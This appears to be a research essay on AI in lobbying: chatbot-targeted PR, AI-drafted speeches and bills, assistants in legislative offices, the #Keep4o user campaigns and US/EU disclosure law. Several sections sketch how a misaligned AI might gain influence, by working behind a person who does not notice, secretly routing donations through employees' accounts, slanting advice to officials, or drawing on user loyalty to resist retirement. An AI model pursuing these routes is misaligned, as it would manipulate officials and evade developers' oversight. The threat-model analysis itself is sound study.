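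A chatbot's answer about the spare-parts clause depends on its training and, if it searches the web, on the pages it finds. A PR firm can do little about the training, but it can influence the pages. It can publish the company's cost study with clear, quotable figures, get trade newspapers to report it, and ask websites to correct mistakes. It can then ask several chatbots the same questions, repeating them because the answers vary, to see whether the company's figures appear.

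This should work best on obscure subjects. If only four web pages discuss the clause and three of them rely on the company's study, an aide who asks a chatbot about it will probably see the $40 million estimate. The company's argument would have reached her without a meeting, and she might trust it more because it came from a seemingly neutral source. But the chatbot may not have checked the figure with anyone, as a good reporter would. The rival manufacturer could reply with its own study.

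Firms have much less control over chatbots than over their own advertisements. Campaigns & Elections' *Political Pros Weigh the Pros and Cons of AI* describes a Republican digital strategist who sees AI search tools as a major unknown for campaigns. A column promoted by O'Dwyer's urges PR teams to watch how often AI developers update their models, since an update can undo months of work. Penta's survey shows that officials use AI, but it doesn't show that PR firms have changed the answers those officials get.

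### A share of the tasks is not the job

Even in jobs that suit AI well, people use it for far fewer tasks than it could help with. Anthropic estimated that a language model could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, but found that people brought 33 percent of tasks to Claude at work. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

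One explanation it mentions is the *O-ring model*, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model calculates a job's value by multiplying together the quality of every task, so one badly done task can ruin the whole job. Suppose a lobbyist has ten tasks and does each at a quality of 0.9. The value of her work is ten 0.9s multiplied together, or about 0.35. If AI raises the five text tasks to a perfect 1, the value rises to 0.59. An AI working alone that does the same five perfectly but manages only 0.5 on the others produces 0.03. A client would therefore do better to hire the lobbyist, even though the AI does half of the tasks better than she does.

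These numbers are invented, and real lobbying is more forgiving, since a dull fundraising breakfast doesn't make a good memo less useful. Some clients need only part of the job. A trade association that pays a firm mainly for weekly reports on new bills could replace that firm with AI now. The heater company could not, because it needs the meeting on Thursday.

Usage data also don't capture what Tomlinson and colleagues call "the connecting glue between tasks". When the aide mentions that the sponsor might accept seven years, the lobbyist has to rewrite the memo, change what she asks of the rival manufacturer and prepare the client for a compromise. A list of tasks includes the memo and the phone calls, but not recognizing that the aide's remark affects all of them.

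The first effect of AI on the trade may be that firms hire fewer junior staff. Anthropic found that since ChatGPT's release, the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 14 percent compared with 2022, though the result was only just statistically significant. That figure covers the whole economy, and nobody seems to have measured the same thing in lobbying firms. But the tools these firms are adopting do the work of junior staff, such as covering hearings and summarising bills. Junior staff also meet young legislative aides at hearings, and some of those aides will be running offices in ten years. A firm that hires fewer juniors now may later have fewer lobbyists with access to those offices.

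## How an AI might gain access, relationships and reputation

The obvious objection to an AI lobbyist is that nobody would agree to meet with it. It has never worked for a senator, it can't attend a fundraising breakfast, and an aide it misled would have no good way to punish it. Better memos don't solve this, because about half the tasks in the water-heater case depend on who performs them.

But an AI may not need standing of its own. It could work behind a person who already has it, pay for introductions, advise officials from inside their offices, win the loyalty of its users, or influence people whom others trust.

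### Letting a person front the work

In the simplest arrangement, a person still attends the meetings and AI does nearly everything else. Some politicians already give speeches drafted by AI. For The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics*, journalists ran British parliamentary debates through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. They found that AI had drafted about one in ten of the words, up from almost none in 2024. In Canada's House of Commons the share was as high as 20 percent in late 2025, according to CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026). Pangram classified all of a June 2026 speech by Steve Yemm, a Labour MP, as AI-written, and Yemm says his office uses AI to help prepare speeches.

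Pangram's makers advertise only one false alarm in 24,000 texts, but detecting AI-written text can't show whether an MP or the AI chose the argument. An AI that puts an MP's existing position into words is doing what a lobbyist does when she writes a speech for an ally. It has much more influence if the MP asks it what to think of a bill he hasn't read. The Economist's figures don't separate these cases.

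Lobbying groups and congressional staff now ask Claude or ChatGPT to write bills, according to MixNews' *ChatGPT и Claude всё чаще пишут законопроекты для Конгресса США* (2026), a Russian-language summary of reporting by Politico. The drafts then go to the House's Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put members' proposals into legal form. The lawyers say that fixing an AI draft can take longer than writing a new bill. Some drafts cite the wrong sections of the US Code. A definition of "state" that covers only the fifty states could also accidentally exclude the District of Columbia and Native American reservations from a federal programme.

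AI can also do part of the work of maintaining a relationship. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) describes a Republican aide who gave Claude his phone contacts and years of text messages. Claude built a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had pitched to them and which exchanges had gone badly. When his boss wanted a television interview about surveillance law, Claude found a contact within moments. A lobbyist could do the same with legislative aides. If she left, her firm could pass the database to her successor, who would know what each aide cared about but would not yet have a relationship with them.

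The person who represents the AI can catch its mistakes, refuse to send something, or take the credit and the influence. That makes this arrangement useful to a client but less reliable for a misaligned AI, which needs the person not to notice what it is doing. However, people may not check closely. In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed a summary of a defence amendment that still contained a chatbot's time stamp, and Luna replied that "most staff use it."

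The lobbyist's own calendar also still limits how many clients the two of them can serve.

### Paying for introductions

A client without the right connections can buy access by hiring a firm that has them. In October 2026, Taiwan's de facto embassy in Washington agreed to pay Miller Strategies $300,000 for six months of lobbying, according to Barnes and Gangitano in *K Street’s big eyeroll to Stephen Miller*. In January it had hired another firm, Checkmate Government Relations, to help arrange meetings at the Treasury, the State Department and elsewhere.

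AI companies already spend heavily on lobbying. Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). OpenAI spent $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up 82.5 percent from a year earlier, and Anthropic spent nearly $1.6 million (Quartz, 2026). These payments buy influence for the companies. They would help a misaligned AI only if it could affect how a company spent its money, for example by advising the people who set the budget.

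Under US law, an AI can't own money or sign a contract in its own name, so a person or company has to make any payment, including a political donation, and take legal responsibility for it. Corporations may give unlimited amounts to super PACs but nothing directly to federal candidates, and nobody may donate in another person's name. If a company's AI secretly sent donations to federal candidates through employees' accounts, the company would have broken both rules. But criminal penalties require someone to have acted knowingly and wilfully, so prosecutors might have nobody to charge if no employee knew.

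If the model of lobbyists as gatekeepers is right, the most valuable lobbyists are also the hardest to hire for a doubtful cause. A lobbyist who couldn't find out who was really behind a request would be risking her reputation on something she couldn't judge.

### Advice from inside an office

The briefings on veterans' bills suggest that legislators listen more to their own side's staff than to an outside advocate. If so, an AI may be best placed as an assistant that the office chose for itself. Its answers would reach officials much as a staffer's do, with no meeting needed and no client's name attached. Some offices already use AI assistants, but nobody has tested whether legislators treat an assistant's advice like a staffer's, so this comparison is an inference.

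Both houses of Congress allow staff to use Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work, and the House also allows Claude. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that staff use about half of them. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and help write questions for them. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity firms were buying family homes. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare on long drives. He compares it to sitting with an expert but says he can't be sure it is right.

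If those roughly 3,000 Copilot users each ask five questions a day, the model gives 15,000 answers a day to people who write briefings and amendments. No lobbying firm has nearly that many conversations. AI's influence may be greatest where officials have the least help. South Dakota lawmakers have no full-time staff, and Amber Hulse, a state senator there, uses AI for policy research, e-mail, speeches and legislation.

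Ministries use AI too, though unevenly. A quarter of British civil servants who answered a 2025 survey said AI saved them at least an hour a week, according to *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026). The share was 57 percent in the science and technology department but about 22 percent in the tax authority, according to *Quarter of civil servants say AI saves them at least an hour* (Government Transformation). Officials also use AI to sort responses from the public. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British government tool that grouped more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In Virginia, the governor ordered every state agency to use an AI system to look for regulations to streamline, aiming to cut regulation by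 a third, according to *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* (McQue).

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* analyses this situation with principal-agent theory, which economists use when one party (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who knows more about it. A politician who asks an AI to analyse a bill may be unable to tell what it left out or which of several competing models is best, and the AI's training may have given it a slant that she doesn't share. Legislators have the same problems with human staff, but a popular model's slant could affect hundreds of offices instead of one.

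Suppose the energy aide in the water-heater case asks Copilot for the arguments about the spare-parts clause, and Copilot always puts manufacturers' costs first. She may not notice, because she has nothing to compare its answers with. The heater company would benefit, but it couldn't have arranged this. This route is most useful to a developer or a misaligned AI whose model officials already use, and least useful to an AI working for an outside client.

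Some evidence suggests that people trust this kind of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human ones, and also more sycophantic. But advice made no difference to donations in that experiment, so people who trust an adviser may not follow its advice.

Several things also limit the assistants. Copilot's settings stop it from criticising parties or politicians. The US House forbids its staff to let AI finalise legislation, but most staff interviewed by The Washington Post said they didn't know the rules, and nobody the Post asked could name a case in which they had been enforced. The Economist found that speeches by British ministers and party leaders rarely seem to be AI-written, so the most powerful politicians may depend on AI the least.

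Officials can also restrict access to a model. In October 2026 Sweden's Government Offices blocked the web versions of ChatGPT and Claude on work computers for security reasons, according to bzh.life's *У Швеції заблокували ChatGPT і Claude на службових комп'ютерах урядовців*. Staff could still use Copilot, and could use ChatGPT and Claude through an approved platform. Checks like this are meant to protect confidential data and would not usually find a slant in a model's advice.

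### The users who campaigned for GPT-4o

An AI with many users already has relationships of a kind, and people have twice organised to keep an AI running. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed the older GPT-4o for most users. Within hours people were posting petitions and testimonials, many with the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying users within days.

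Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a fairly small group may have helped reverse the decision, although OpenAI probably heard from many customers in other ways.

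The second campaign was larger but failed. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship. Campaigners also gave users e-mail templates in three languages through #keep4o's *EU / EEA Consumer Complaint Guide* (2026). The campaign website GPT-4o Restoration mentions a survey prepared for US state attorneys general and proposes that users pay extra to keep the model.

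OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so on 13 February, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. It said it had previously restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth, and that it had since used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. So the users got six more months and some changes to the product, but they couldn't keep the model available once the company decided that few people needed it.

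None of this shows that GPT-4o wanted to survive or tried to recruit anyone. A simpler explanation is that people liked the model and objected when OpenAI took it away. Lai notes that users of Replika, a companion app, were also distraught when its makers removed romantic features. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because its answers were too flattering. A model that flatters users would probably encourage most of their plans, including a petition they already wanted to start, and this could help keep it running even if it had no such aim.

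Evidence of intent might come from private chats in which the model raised its own retirement without being asked, in many unconnected conversations, and suggested protest more often when protest was likely to work. Lai and Wu studied public posts, which can't show this.

Users' attachment to a model could still be a safety problem without any intent on the model's part. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model trained to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If developers keep the models that users fight for, such models will become more common, even if none of them is trying to survive. An AI with political aims could try to use the same loyalty, but it would have to ask more of users. The campaigners wanted to keep a model they used every day, while most of them would get no obvious benefit from a law that weakens oversight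 of AI.

It is also unclear how reliably repeated conversations build trust. Wu describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues that followed 25 Replika users for 12 weeks. Their relationships with the chatbot generally developed gradually as they kept talking to it, but varied widely from person to person. Because the sample was very small and everyone in it had chosen a companion app, the study can't show how much a typical user would come to trust an assistant, or whether that trust would extend to its views on energy policy.

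### Creators and friends

Better evidence that familiarity builds political influence comes from an experiment with humans. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 before the 2024 election. From August to December, they randomly encouraged some of them to follow five *social media creators*, people who build a following by posting their own videos and other content. One group was recommended progressive creators who mostly discussed politics. Another was recommended progressive creators who mostly posted about other things but occasionally covered a policy issue, and a third was recommended creators who almost never mentioned politics. A further group received no recommendations.

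Recommending creators had only a modest effect on what people watched, so the researchers also offered some participants $20 for each of nine quizzes they passed about the creators' non-political videos. These participants watched an average of 11 to 15 videos from each creator. Around election time, those with either kind of progressive creator held more liberal views on policy than those with non-political creators. The difference was about 0.1 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. Their donations also favored liberal over conservative causes by around 10 percentage points more than those of the non-political group.

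The creators who rarely discussed politics were about as influential on policy as those who discussed it constantly, and participants rated them as more trustworthy and informative. Since they made far fewer political videos, each one probably had a much larger effect. People who felt most connected to their creators were persuaded the most. Summaries of similar political messages sent by text and e-mail generally had smaller effects, but they also took less attention.

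An AI could try to use this trust by paying creators, pitching ideas to them or writing their scripts. Many of the creators in the experiment were fellows of a programme that helped them make videos on policy issues, so an organisation can evidently work through creators. For the heater company, the ideal creator might be one who makes home-repair videos and mentions once that the spare-parts clause would raise prices. But she would risk her followers' trust, and they might care more about being able to repair their heaters than about the price.

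The experiment also found no effect on voter turnout, protests or other political participation. Chmel and colleagues suggest that high turnout in 2024 may have made people harder to mobilise. The experiment may underestimate persuasion among real followers, who choose their creators and probably feel closer to them, but a campaign can't pay millions of people to watch videos.

Friends may be better than strangers at getting people to act. Before the 2018 midterms, an app called Outvote helped users text friends reminders to vote, and randomised part of the process. Aaron Schein and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a friend's text raised turnout by about 8 percentage points, though the app's design made the effect difficult to measure. The letters from strangers in Wisconsin raised it by at most 0.6 points. An AI could draw on existing friendships by asking a willing user to text five friends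 and drafting the messages for her. The effect may depend partly on friends believing that she wrote to them herself, and it could weaken if such texts became common.

### Whether an AI can register as a lobbyist

An AI almost certainly can't register as a lobbyist in the United States. The Lobbying Disclosure Act treats lobbyists as individuals, and the U.S. House of Representatives describes a lobbying firm as having "one or more individuals" who meet the definition of a lobbyist. An AI can't be a client either, because the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act* page defines a client as a person or entity that pays someone to lobby. If a misaligned AI persuaded a trade association to hire a lobbyist, the public report would name the association.

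Firms must register within 45 days after a lobbyist first contacts an official or is hired to do so, whichever comes first, according to the Act's text on GovInfo. They don't have to report whether AI did the research or wrote the memo. An e-mail to an official on a client's behalf counts as a lobbying contact, but the Act was not written for e-mails that software composes and sends by itself. The person who set up the software seems the natural one to hold responsible, but a company selling an automated lobbying service might argue that no individual made the contact, so it employed no lobbyists and didn't have to register.

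AI could also reduce disclosure by saving people time. Someone who spends less than 20 percent of their work for a client on lobbying over three months doesn't count as a lobbyist, according to an unofficial summary by PolicyRisk. Suppose a consultant works 100 hours for the heater company in a quarter, including 10 hours talking to officials and 15 hours preparing for those talks. Lobbying takes up 25 percent of her time, so she has to register. If AI does the preparation, she still talks to officials for 10 hours, but that is only about 12 percent of her remaining 85 hours, so she no longer has to register.

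A bill in Congress, H.R. 7231, would lower the threshold to 10 percent, which would cover her again. Paid advisers who direct other people's lobbying contacts would also count as lobbyists, according to Congress.wiki's *Lobbyist Loophole Closure Act*. Much of the work AI does best now needs no disclosure. Bloomberg Law's *Social Media ‘Unlobbyists’ Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) lists influencers, PR, polling and paid grassroots campaigns among the activities largely exempt from federal lobbying reports.

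California goes further in one respect, because its Political Reform Act, according to CalMatters, already forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms to create a false appearance of public support or to send officials messages in a real person's name without that person's consent. The ban applies whether or not they use AI, and a 2026 bill, AB 1736, proposed extending it to companies that employ lobbyists.

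The European Union's Transparency Register also leaves out an AI acting for itself, because it is open only to people, organisations and informal groups that try to influence EU policy. But it covers more kinds of work than the US Act, including grassroots campaigns and preparing position papers and amendments. Lobbyists have no general legal duty to join, but they must register to meet European commissioners. They report their clients, spending and how many people do the work, but not which software those people use.

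The EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also say that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A PR firm that properly checks its press releases could therefore use AI to write all of them without saying so. The rule for published text wouldn't cover a private memo to an official.

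### Shared risk, accountability and suspicion

Suppose the committee chair is willing to change fifteen years to seven, but expects consumer groups to attack her for it. She wants the heater company and its rival to defend the deal together in public. She has reason to trust their promises because both companies will have to deal with her again, and their executives will look bad if they back out. An AI can help write the agreement, but its own promises carry no such risk unless somebody with something to lose has agreed to back them.

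Officials can also hold people responsible in ways that don't carry over to an AI. A member of Congress can fire a speechwriter, and a lobbyist who knowingly and corruptly breaks the disclosure law can go to prison for up to five years. A developer can retrain or retire a model, but nobody knows whether that prospect would deter the model as prison deters a person. The developer's reputation is a better guarantee of good conduct, if the developer can control what its models do.

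Meeting in person may become more important as officials grow more suspicious of lobbying. In November 2026 the White House began requiring its staff to get legal approval before meeting registered lobbyists on its grounds. Lobbyists told Barnes and Gangitano that staff would meet them in nearby clubs and restaurants instead. During the Obama administration, staff and lobbyists met at a coffee shop across the street to keep the meetings out of the visitor logs. An AI could prepare the lobbyist for such a meeting, but an official who leaves the building to avoid a record is unlikely to want software there listening and taking notes.

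Suspicion of AI is also widespread. In The Economist's polling, British voters strongly disapproved of politicians using AI to write, and disliked it most in speeches. That gives politicians a reason to hide their use of AI, but not necessarily to stop. Suspicion is probably most effective against an AI that contacts an office from outside and discloses that it is an AI. An aide who would delete an e-mail from an AI lobbyist may still ask Copilot to summarise a bill.
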